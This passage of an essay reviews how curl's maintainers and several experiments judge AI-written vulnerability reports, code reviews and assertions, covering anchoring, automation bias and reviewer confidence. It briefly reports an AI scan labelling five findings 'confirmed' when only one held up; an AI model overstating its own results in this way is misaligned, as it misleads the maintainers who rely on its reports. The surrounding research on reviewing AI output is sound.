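Ending the bounty may have improved the reports curl receives, since people who can't earn anything have less reason to send in a machine's guesses, but other things changed around the same time. curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when the bounty ended, then moved back on March 1, about when Stenberg noticed the improvement. Models were also getting better in those months, and more skilled people were using them. In February, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, was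 not sure that he could tell anything reliably from the drop in reports. HackerOne had also compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found no meaningful increase in their reports while curl's rose sharply. The bounty therefore can't have been the whole cause of curl's trouble, and the later flood of reports came after it had ended.

curl's history can show the burden false reports place on maintainers and the kinds of mistakes models make. It can't isolate the effect of the written argument on maintainers' judgement, because no one gave them the same findings with and without it. The team's own verdicts are also the only record of which reports were right, so nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities it rejected, though curl publishes nearly all closed reports, which lets outsiders object.

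### A real bug that is not a vulnerability

A bug is any behaviour that the developers did not intend. It becomes a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to harm people who use the software in a reasonable way. Stenberg calls deciding between the two one of the toughest parts of his job, and he found it tough before any model was involved.

In *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, Stenberg (2022) discusses a report from March of that year about curl's handling of MQTT, a protocol for messages between devices. If a server closes the connection in the middle of a message, curl doesn't detect the closure. It repeatedly tries to read the rest of the message and gets nothing, which keeps the processor busy. By default, no time limit stops the loop, and a malicious server can easily trigger it. The reporter called this a denial-of-service vulnerability, meaning that an attacker could use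 it to make a system unusable.

Stenberg agreed with the technical description but not that the loop was a vulnerability. Any server can make a transfer last forever by not sending the rest of the data. An application that sets no time limit has already accepted that risk, and one that sets a limit will also escape the loop. A very fast connection can keep the processor as busy as the loop does, at least until the transfer ends. Stenberg conceded that closing a connection takes an attacker less effort than holding one open, but he did not think this mattered. The reporter disagreed, and curl fixed the loop as an ordinary bug.

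A reviewer could have confirmed everything in that report from curl's source code. But the decision rested on what applications already have to tolerate, which depends on how people use curl. Models have trouble judging this. Stenberg's October slides describe the newer reports as "polished, professional, often wrong about security", although he adds that they are accurate often enough.

In May 2026, for example, curl received the results of a scan that someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model had run for the project. The report listed five vulnerabilities that the AI itself had labeled "confirmed", which Stenberg found a little amusing. After several hours of review, the security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

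In November, OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic checks open-source projects for flaws, sent curl a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classified 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three others were not bugs. The remaining report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

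Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing, but only one in nine was a vulnerability by curl's standards. This difference matters when interpreting the 94.2% of candidates that Anthropic's outside security firms confirmed across many projects, because a reviewer who asks whether a flaw is real and a maintainer who asks whether it endangers anyone could reach very different totals from the same batch.

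Part of the gap arises because curl had recently raised its requirements for the lowest severity level, after models kept finding odd sequences of options that nobody is likely to use. The project now classifies some findings as bugs that it would have called vulnerabilities in the spring. The change is defensible, but it means that a "false positive" in these figures is sometimes a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

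### Why better reports take longer to judge

A maintainer can reject a fabricated report as soon as one essential part turns out not to exist, but a correct description of a real bug takes longer to assess. The team has to reproduce the behaviour, read what the documentation promises, consider which applications could run into it, and decide how much harm would follow. If the bug is a vulnerability, they also have to trace when the error entered the code and write a public advisory. In his October slides, Stenberg estimated that this work takes hours to days per issue and wrote that higher-quality reports take more time. The fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

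Even then, the verdict may not hold. One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg, who has been deciding such cases for decades, confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release and then took it back as "just a bug" (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*).

A detailed justification probably helps a maintainer confirm more quickly that a bug exists. It seems to help much less with judging whether the bug matters, where the models are weakest, and the maintainer still has to read it. The longest report in one week of December 2025 was 736 lines long, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. He complains that the explanations are convoluted and often repetitive, and says that human reports are still easily better in this respect. He wants a person to briefly explain the problem in the first paragraph, with the full report underneath.

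Some of the November findings came with suggested patches, and a few of those were almost exactly right. More often a maintainer had to work through the long report and then write the fix.

The person who submitted the report may not be able to help either. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that many people now submitting reports don't know enough to answer maintainers' questions about them. In the MQTT case the two sides could argue about the verdict, but a person who only passes on a model's text can't explain why something is missing from it, and may ask the model again.

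### What a working proof of concept settles

The fabricated HTTP/3 report included a proof of concept with server code and a launch script. The code depended on a patch that would not apply, though it looked like the strongest evidence in the report. Until someone runs the code, a reviewer learns almost nothing from the fact that a report includes a proof of concept.

When the code does run, it shows that the program behaves as described, at least in that version and under those conditions. Stenberg welcomes the spread of good reproducers, which he writes were once a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now take "a prompt or two". Prose has also become easier to produce, and it has lost more of its value as evidence than reproducers have. A long, careful report was once a sign that a person had spent days on the problem, and now it is a very weak one, but a reproducer that crashes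 the program still demonstrates the crash.

But a running demonstration doesn't show that the behaviour is wrong or that it endangers anyone. Anthropic's 45 findings came with reproducers, and the maintainers judged that 40 of them were not vulnerabilities. A program that sent half a message over MQTT and closed the connection would have reproduced the busy loop, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute about it.

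The severity of a vulnerability can remain unsettled even when nobody doubts that the vulnerability is real. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free that Tong had found with OSS Scanner in the way curl uploads data over HTTP/2. The report included a Docker image, a packaged environment for reproducing the problem. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg praised the report and the reproducer, and called the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time.

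The team then had to estimate how dangerous the flaw was outside that environment. For an attack to work, the victim must upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The attacker must know the victim's type of processor, get data into the right place in memory even though the layout differs between systems, and fit the malicious code into about 23 bytes. An attempt would most likely just crash curl, so the team rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical. The team could not have judged this from a packaged demonstration, because it holds constant the conditions that vary among real users.

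### Other programs, and the shortage of reviewers

Google's bounty program for open-source software had received many AI-written reports with hallucinated explanations of how to trigger a vulnerability, or descriptions of bugs with little effect on security. In a March 2026 statement quoted in Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, the team said it would now require "higher-quality proof" for certain tiers of project. Reporters could provide either a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or a patch that the project had already accepted. Despite the headline, the quoted passage contains no ban on using AI.

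This did not solve the problem. Google stopped taking new reports of product vulnerabilities in the program from October 1 until early 2027, according to HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (2026), an article in the Hungarian trade press. The share of automated submissions had jumped, and the great majority were invalid. HWSW doesn't report how many of the invalid submissions included the required proof.

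Other programs stopped for different reasons. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April over low-quality reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, also suspended payouts. HackerOne explained that people were finding vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. True reports can therefore overwhelm a program, just as false ones can. Long after the AI slop had stopped arriving, curl accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest.

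Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, argues that the most burdensome reports are those that look as if they might be real, take a skilled person an hour to rule out, and turn out to be nothing. Obvious junk is quick to close, says Casey Ellis, who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd. Ellis relays figures from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue, where submissions have risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to rule out each of these reports, so at the current rate Microsoft spends at least 2,400 hours a month on them, the working time of about fifteen people. At a tenth of the volume, even a 42% share would have meant only 420 hours.

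Ellis admits that platforms like Bugcrowd designed their queues this way. Wrongly dismissing a report can also alienate the person who found the vulnerability, so the platforms gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt, which was sensible while plausible but false reports were rare. Under that rule, a model's fluent justification can make a report plausible enough to take up an hour of an expert's time, whether or not the finding is true and even if nobody is convinced that the vulnerability exists.

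Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), arguing that the hard part is now deciding which potential flaws are real, not finding them, since maintainers can run the same models as everyone else. He thinks reading strangers' reports is about as productive as reading a model's raw output, and that outsiders can't contribute much to triage unless the maintainers already trust them.

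curl's experience with Aisle, a company that searches code with AI tools, fits the exception. Aisle's engineers have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group, and have contributed several dozen changes to the code themselves. Stenberg credits the accuracy of their findings and the skilled people who stand behind them.

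## Developers who start from a machine-written code review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an experiment comparing reviewers who had a machine's text with reviewers who did not, a comparison missing from curl's records. They studied ordinary code review, in which a developer reads a colleague's code and lists what should change before the project adopts it. Like an auditor, a code reviewer has to search for problems as well as judge those that others have reported, so the experiment can show what people miss when they start from a machine's list.

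### Three ways to begin a review

The 29 participants had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. All were professional developers except for one graduate student, who had previously worked as a developer. They reviewed six small programs, such as a to-do list and a number converter. Each program had a Java version and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 issues across these twelve versions and avoided any that were too easy to spot, such as bugs that crash the program.

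In the first condition, developers started with only the code. For the second, the researchers simply asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4) for a detailed review, which developers got along with the code. In the third, the code came with a review that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants it was generated automatically. It represented a future tool that finds every important issue.

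The supplied comments appeared beside the relevant lines in the developer's editor. Developers could keep, reword or delete them and add their own. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition, and each condition had the same mix of programs.

| | No aid | ChatGPT review | Review naming every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
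| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average. (Dividing the means in the table gives 81%, probably because the 89% is an average of each review's own percentage.) Their final reviews were 28 sentences long, compared with 16 for unaided reviews. They listed about four more issues, but no more of the planted ones.

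Most of the issues ChatGPT added were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only moderately, but they rarely gave opposite ratings. In one typical comment, ChatGPT wrote that a method "might benefit from comments explaining the rationale", although the code was already fairly clear. It missed a bug in the number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

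The 89% is easy to over-interpret because a reviewer loses almost nothing by keeping a comment that the code's author has to act on. Authors are much more selective. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid comments from AI review tools on GitHub led to a change, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of valid human comments. Tufano and colleagues also planted no false comments in the supplied reviews, so their experiment provides little evidence of how often developers accept wrong ones.

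Developers who started from a supplied review took longer on average, although the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as errors. Even when the supplied review named every planted issue, developers spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote everything themselves. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code, which is just as necessary when the comment is correct. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar result from randomized trials, in which showing AI-written patches to reviewers slowed reviews substantially.

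### How a true comment can hide a worse flaw

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first information received and adjust too little afterwards. Psychologists usually demonstrate it with numbers, but in code review the anchor can be a place in the code. Tufano and colleagues concluded that developers who began with a supplied review looked mainly at the places it flagged. Three developers who reviewed the Java number converter unaided raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented. Three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues.

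In an audit, this would produce omission errors. Suppose a model's review includes a correct explanation of how an oversized entry would overflow a buffer because a logging function lacks a length check. The reviewer follows the explanation, confirms the flaw and writes it up, but never opens another file containing a function that lets anyone reset the administrator's password.

A reviewer can miss other flaws in the code even when the model's comment is true and its explanation is sound. The comment may also come with a working proof of concept. Making the justification easier to verify would not help the reviewer find the other flaws, because it covers only the one the model reported. A more detailed justification might do harm by taking up time that the reviewer could have spent on the rest of the code. The usual records would not reveal the missed flaws, since they would show only one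 finding that was correctly accepted.

How strongly the experiment supports this account depends on how much ChatGPT's findings overlapped with what developers would have found alone. ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found half. If the two tended to find different issues, developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews should have found about half of the remaining issues, for a total of about 71%. The actual median was 50%, which would then be a large loss. If ChatGPT found only issues that developers would have noticed anyway, the result would have been 50% even without anchoring. The actual overlap was presumably somewhere between these two cases.

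The line counts have a similar weakness. Each aided review covered about as much code as an unaided one, but the aided reviews overlapped more, so together they covered fewer different lines. Some of that overlap is automatic, because two developers who keep the same supplied comment have both commented on the same line.

The results from developers given the complete review are some evidence against strong anchoring. These developers kept the four supplied issues and reported about 5.6 others. Unaided developers found roughly two of the four planted issues in a typical program, so about 5.7 of the issues they reported were others. A short, accurate list therefore seems to have barely reduced the number of other issues people reported, although this is a rough calculation from averages. ChatGPT's longer list may have been more distracting, or it may have included more of the issues people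 would have reported themselves.

The sample is also small, so the published regression results are consistent with a ChatGPT review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be underpowered and call their observations preliminary.

### When a comment works as a reminder

An earlier experiment tested more directly whether a comment about one bug distracts people from another. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review one of two short Java changes, both with three planted bugs. About half saw a comment that appeared to come from an earlier reviewer and pointed out one of the bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found a second bug of the same type and how many found a bug of a different type.

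In one change, the comment was about a null pointer error, which occurs when a program tries to use an object that isn't there. Reviewers rarely check the values passed to a function for this error. Of the developers who saw the comment, 62% found the second null pointer error, compared with 11% of those who didn't see it. In the other change, the comment was about an ordinary mistake in the program's logic, and seeing it made no clear difference to whether developers found another one.

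The researchers expected the comment to make people overlook the different type of bug, but found no significant sign that it did. Across both changes, 27 of the 43 developers who saw a comment found the different bug (63%), as did 30 of the 42 who saw none (71%). With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 28 percentage points to a rise of about 11. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as helpful reminders. The evidence for that is strong, but there is only weak evidence that comments don't make developers miss other types of bug.

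A reminder like this could be valuable in an audit, since a programmer who forgets a check once has often forgotten it in several places. A model's comment that names the general mistake as well as the line might prompt the reviewer to look for other instances. But Spadini and colleagues showed people one comment about a change they could read in full, whereas ChatGPT's reviews contained nearly nine points on average. An auditor may get dozens of comments, spread over a program too large to read in full.

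### Security flaws and newer models

Most of the issues that Tufano and colleagues planted were quality problems, such as duplicated code, overlong methods and documentation that didn't match the program. Only 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% of those in the Python programs were functional defects, and the researchers did not set out to plant security vulnerabilities. Participants could also read each program from start to finish in one sitting. Anchoring could well be worse in an audit, where auditors can't read all the code and choose which files to read based on the first pointers they get. It could also be weaker, since auditors are trained to distrust what they are given.

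GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would miss fewer serious bugs. No direct replication with a newer model seems to have appeared. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which benchmarks AI review agents, still cited this experiment as its controlled evidence on how AI reviews affect experts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias in reviews of AI-written code among the subjects that still need controlled studies.

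In the 2024 experiment, developers given the complete review adopted its findings and spent no less time reviewing. Because that review included every planted issue, this result doesn't show what developers do when an otherwise excellent review omits something. That is now the important case, because a reviewer whose tool has been right all month may have good reason to stop searching just before it misses a serious vulnerability.

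Records from real projects suggest that people add little when a newer tool reviews the code first. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, analysed 1.02 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 207 open-source projects. In 75% to 95% of the pull requests where an AI agent began the review or several agents took part, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project adopted the change. People typically wrote four comments when they commented first and a language model joined in later, compared with two in reviews without any AI.

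Zhong and colleagues found that agent-led reviews were faster than human-only ones in two of the three groups of projects they studied. It is unknown whether agent-led reviews missed more bugs, because the study judged quality by warning signs in the review process. AI-assisted reviews showed more of these signs, but the increase came mainly from one, a single reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. A tool that reviews everything will trigger that sign automatically. Projects also used agents more for routine maintenance, where a change may need only one short comment.

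Reviewers' habits may also shift over months, which a single session can't capture. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, although the code changes had not become smaller. Their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The study didn't check whether the approved code was sound, so some of the shift toward approving AI-written code may be justified trust.

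### Who should look first

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves and submit their comments before they see the model's comments. The model's comments would then not anchor the reviewer's search, but could still add what the reviewer had missed. The researchers did not test this order, and no published experiment on code review seems to have done it.

Their advice conflicts with what many developers want. Some respondents to the survey in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected AI to pick out routine problems before any person looks at the code. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that presented its review at the start with one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they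 knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment did not measure how many bugs they caught.

Evidence from outside programming gives some support to the human-first order. Berger and colleagues compared two ways of combining people and AI on their ten datasets. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. The alternative was more accurate on every dataset, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

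However, separate judgement was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement when the AI was wrong, which is the case that matters most here. People who disagreed with wrong advice usually kept their own answer, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People and AI tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, so a fresh opinion often repeats the AI's mistake. Separate judgement was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

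If a person and a model search for vulnerabilities separately, the team can combine their lists and check every item instead of settling disagreements by vote. The benefit depends on how much the lists differ, and a vulnerability that is hard for both to find will still be missing.

Reviewing the code before seeing the model's review doesn't protect the reviewer's judgement afterwards either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone and then revised them with AI advice. They gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own, whether it improved their estimate or made it worse, and time pressure increased its influence. An auditor who has marked a function as suspicious might likewise delete that note after seeing that the model didn't mention the function. Having reviewers submit their comments before they see the model's, as Tufano and colleagues suggest,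 would at least leave a record of what they first thought.

Having reviewers read the code before they see the model's review suits an audit in which somebody will read the code anyway. It is much less useful in triage, where the reviewer opens the file because of the model's finding. A triage tool could show the location and the alleged flaw before the model's justification, but this is also untested.

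### Trust and agreement with more or less explanation

Tufano and colleagues compared reviewers who had a machine's comments with reviewers who had none. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave every reviewer GPT-4o's recommendation to accept or reject each change, and varied the amount of supporting text. Their 34 participants, about half of them working developers, each judged nine real pull requests from a collection of simple Python programs.

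Participants saw three of the verdicts alone, three with review comments of about 320 words per change, and three with both comments and inline explanations, which added about 470 words. For the inline explanations, the tool highlighted pieces of the code, and participants could hover over each one to read how it supported the comment and the verdict. GPT-4o wrote these explanations in a separate step after giving its verdict, so they may be rationalizations rather than an account of how it decided.

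| | Verdict alone | Verdict with comments | Verdict with comments and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | 68 of 102 (66.67%) | 91 of 102 (89.22%) | 79 of 102 (77.45%) |
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Participants trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanations, but they agreed with it most often when they saw only its comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that comments alone make a verdict seem reasonable, while a fuller explanation gives people more to object to. Participants' written reasons partly fit this idea. Every remark that doubted the AI's reasoning came from the condition with inline explanations. One participant noticed that the AI's argument seemed plausible but contradicted its verdict, and decided against the AI.

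If fuller explanations do prompt this kind of scrutiny, they would be very useful in security work. But neither the difference in agreement nor the difference in trust between the two conditions with explanations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A programming error also made the shuffling uneven, so certain pull requests appeared more often in certain conditions. Some of the differences may therefore reflect which pull requests people saw.

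The larger problem is that GPT-4o's verdict matched the project's real decision on all nine pull requests. Anyone who followed the AI without reading anything would have scored 100%. The participant who spotted the contradiction went against the real decision, so their answer counted as a mistake even though they had read carefully. Because the study included no wrong verdicts, the results can't show whether the explanations helped people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones or just made them more likely to agree. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose an experiment that pairs each of the three levels of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations.

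*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a code change containing a suggested revision, which was correct for some and incorrect for others. The researchers also varied how complex the code was and whether a label credited the suggestion to a person or an AI. The label made no statistically supported difference, unlike in the patch experiment by Iannone and colleagues, where students avoided patches credited to a language model. But reviewers accepted incorrect suggestions more often when the code was harder to understand.

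## Programmers who judge machine-written checks with comments

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the one Gao and colleagues proposed. They showed programmers correct and incorrect assertions written by language models and varied the explanations that came with them. An assertion is an executable statement of what a function must satisfy. If the function returns a result that breaks the assertion, the program stops with an error.

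A reviewer can run an assertion. A model that labels a function safe might add an assertion that the function never writes past the end of its buffer, and a tester could then try thousands of inputs to look for a violation. This is only useful if the assertion checks for the right thing. Someone has to judge whether it does, and the model can easily add a comment to help them.

### Two assertions about two lists

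The 86 participants all knew Python, and two thirds were professional developers. In an online survey, each judged ten assertions about short functions. Half of the assertions were correct. Participants saw the function, a description of what it should do, the assertion and, in most cases, a comment describing the assertion. They were told to assume that the function worked.

One function takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion filters the first list, keeping each value that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the function's output. It then sorts the remaining values and checks that they match the output.

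Suppose the lists are [1,1,2] and [1,4], so the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps each element of the first list that is in the second list and appears once in the output. Both 1s pass these tests and the 2 doesn't, so the assertion builds [1,1]. This doesn't match [1], so the assertion rejects a correct answer.

Only 10% of the people who judged this assertion recognized that it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who judged the correct one recognized that it was right. These percentages are rough, since they fit 1 person in 10 and 12 in 13. This function also had the widest gap in the experiment. The incorrect assertion passes both worked examples in the function's description because neither repeats a value in the first list, so a careful reader who tried them would have been reassured.

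### Equal confidence, right or wrong

Across all 26 functions, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They would have caught about as many of the incorrect assertions by tossing a coin. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 0.6 and the threshold about −0.33, so participants were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting both.

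The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. A team that asked reviewers to flag the verdicts they felt unsure about would have learned almost nothing about where the mistakes were.

Participants who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who detected the error took 123. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about equally long (103 and 108 seconds). Finding an error seems to take extra work, which people may skip when an assertion looks plausible. But making people spend longer might not help, since those who had comments to read took longer and were not clearly more accurate.

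### Exact comments and partial ones

Kaufman and colleagues compared five conditions, shown here with the comments for the correct assertion about the two lists.

| Comment | What it told the reader | Average time per assertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94 seconds |
| Exact | The output contains only shared elements, sorted and without repeats | 115 seconds |
| Over-specified | The same, but each element must also occur exactly once in both lists | 110 seconds |
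| Under-specified | The output contains only shared elements and is sorted | 112 seconds |
| Incorrect | The output contains every shared element | 105 seconds |

The researchers preregistered a prediction that comments would help, depending on their quality. They found no significant benefit, even from exact comments. However, each condition had only about 140 judgements, so a difference of around ten percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected. An earlier experiment with 277 programmers, summarized in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Commenting source code* (2021), also found that comments had no significant effect on whether people completed small programming tasks correctly.

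Under-specified comments appeared to do the most harm. They lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% relative to exact comments, and they raised confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. Accuracy was 54% with under-specified comments and 63% with none, but Kaufman and colleagues treat this difference in accuracy as anecdotal.

The evidence that confidence rose is stronger than the evidence that accuracy fell. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that each of their statistical models estimated all the effects together. The accuracy result (p = 0.037) would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing exact comments with the three other kinds. The confidence result (p = 0.005) would still be significant after a correction for comparing all four kinds with no comment.

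Everything in an under-specified comment can be true, which may be why it is hard to distrust. The assertions that participants had to catch were wrong because they checked for a condition that a correct output need not meet, and a partial comment may omit that condition. In an audit, a model might write that a patch rejects file names containing "../" without mentioning that the check runs before the program decodes the name. A reviewer could confirm that statement and still miss the vulnerability. Reviewers can also miss part of a complete justification by stopping early, as some of the Microsoft developers did after a line or two.

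Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study leaned towards accepting assertions, but there is no clear sign that the comments caused this. If comments simply made people readier to accept, they would have improved accuracy on correct assertions and reduced it on incorrect ones, and the researchers found no such difference.

Comments did affect acceptance in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), an experiment in which 173 programmers attempted a JavaScript problem and then revised their answers with the help of a ChatGPT solution. Participants copied more of the solution when it contained comments, regardless of their expertise. All the solutions were correct, so copying more was harmless, and participants had no errors in them to catch. People may also treat code they can use differently from an assertion they have been asked to judge.

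### How people checked

To find out how people reached their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues had ten more programmers think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions, always with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmers read the English text first and then looked at the code to confirm what they expected.

Many participants matched each part of the assertion to a part of the function's description. This works well when an assertion leaves out a requirement. One participant noticed straight away that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". The method works badly for the example with two lists, because the incorrect assertion includes sorting, membership of both lists and a count of one. Each of these seems to match something in the description, and a reader can find the error only by working out what they do together.

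Other participants traced data through the assertion or tried an example that should pass. They also looked for counterexamples, inputs on which a correct function would break the assertion. A single counterexample proves an assertion wrong, but participants mostly used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had. They gave a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they had already begun to doubt the assertion by some other means. Reviewers who see nothing suspicious in an assertion may therefore never look for a counterexample.

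Twelve of the 50 answers relied at least partly on intuition, a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong. Seven of those 12 were mistaken, compared with four of the other 38.

Overall, the ten programmers were right in 39 of 50 cases (78%), while survey participants were right a little under 60% of the time on the same five functions. Talking through the problem in front of a researcher may have made people check more carefully, in which case many of the survey mistakes were avoidable. The exact comments may also have helped, or these ten people may have been better at the task.

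### Is it trust in AI?

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between correct and incorrect assertions. People may be inclined to accept what an AI writes, or they may find it harder to show that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it included no assertions written by people.

An older experiment found a similar gap without using a language model. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules guaranteed that a robot team would win a game of capture the flag. Participants usually answered correctly when the rules guaranteed a win, but incorrectly when the rules also allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which is a habit that distrusting AI more would not fix.

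Participants in the experiment also saw the rules in English. They preferred this version to the formulas, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. Those who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, did somewhat better overall, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The gap doesn't hold for every function either. For match_parens in the survey by Kaufman and colleagues, 82% of participants recognized the incorrect assertion and only 18% recognized the correct one. The way a particular assertion is written can outweigh whatever leads people to accept assertions in general.

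### How far this reaches into an audit

The comments in this experiment described what an assertion required but gave no argument that it was right. A justification for a security finding would give such an argument, which might persuade more people to accept a wrong verdict or might contain a weak step that reveals the error.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions for an earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), and GPT-3.5 wrote the comments missing from that collection. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but Kaufman and colleagues argue that their results should still hold because they concern human understanding. That is plausible for the difficulty of spotting a logical error, but less clear for comments, because the researchers deliberately gave participants as many comments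 of each bad kind as exact ones.

Neither experiment tested security auditors, and the functions were short and came with a written description of what each should do. Auditors reviewing whole programs often have to work out the intended behaviour themselves. General programming experience may not help much, since neither it nor experience writing assertions predicted accuracy in the survey. Auditors do have practice in breaking rules, which Siu and colleagues suggest could be more useful than practice in writing them.

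Kaufman and colleagues define an incorrect assertion as one that rejects some correct behaviour, so it would produce false positives in an audit. An incomplete assertion is more dangerous because it can let a vulnerability through. Even the correct assertion about the two lists is incomplete, since it would accept an empty list for every input. Participants' ratings of completeness rose with the share of faulty programs that an assertion could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18. Kaufman and colleagues take this as evidence that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but an auditor could hardly rely on such a weak sense.

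### Who finds the counterexample

If people rarely look for counterexamples unless they are already suspicious, a tool could require them to look. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL*, using another version of the capture-the-flag task. Before answering, participants had to produce either three winning plans that obeyed the rules or one losing plan that did. They were right 66% of the time, or 67% if the software told them whether their plans obeyed the rules, compared with 62% for people who did not have to produce plans. The differences were not significant, and the groups were small. The requirement is also weak because someone can meet it by finding three winning plans without thinking of the losing one.

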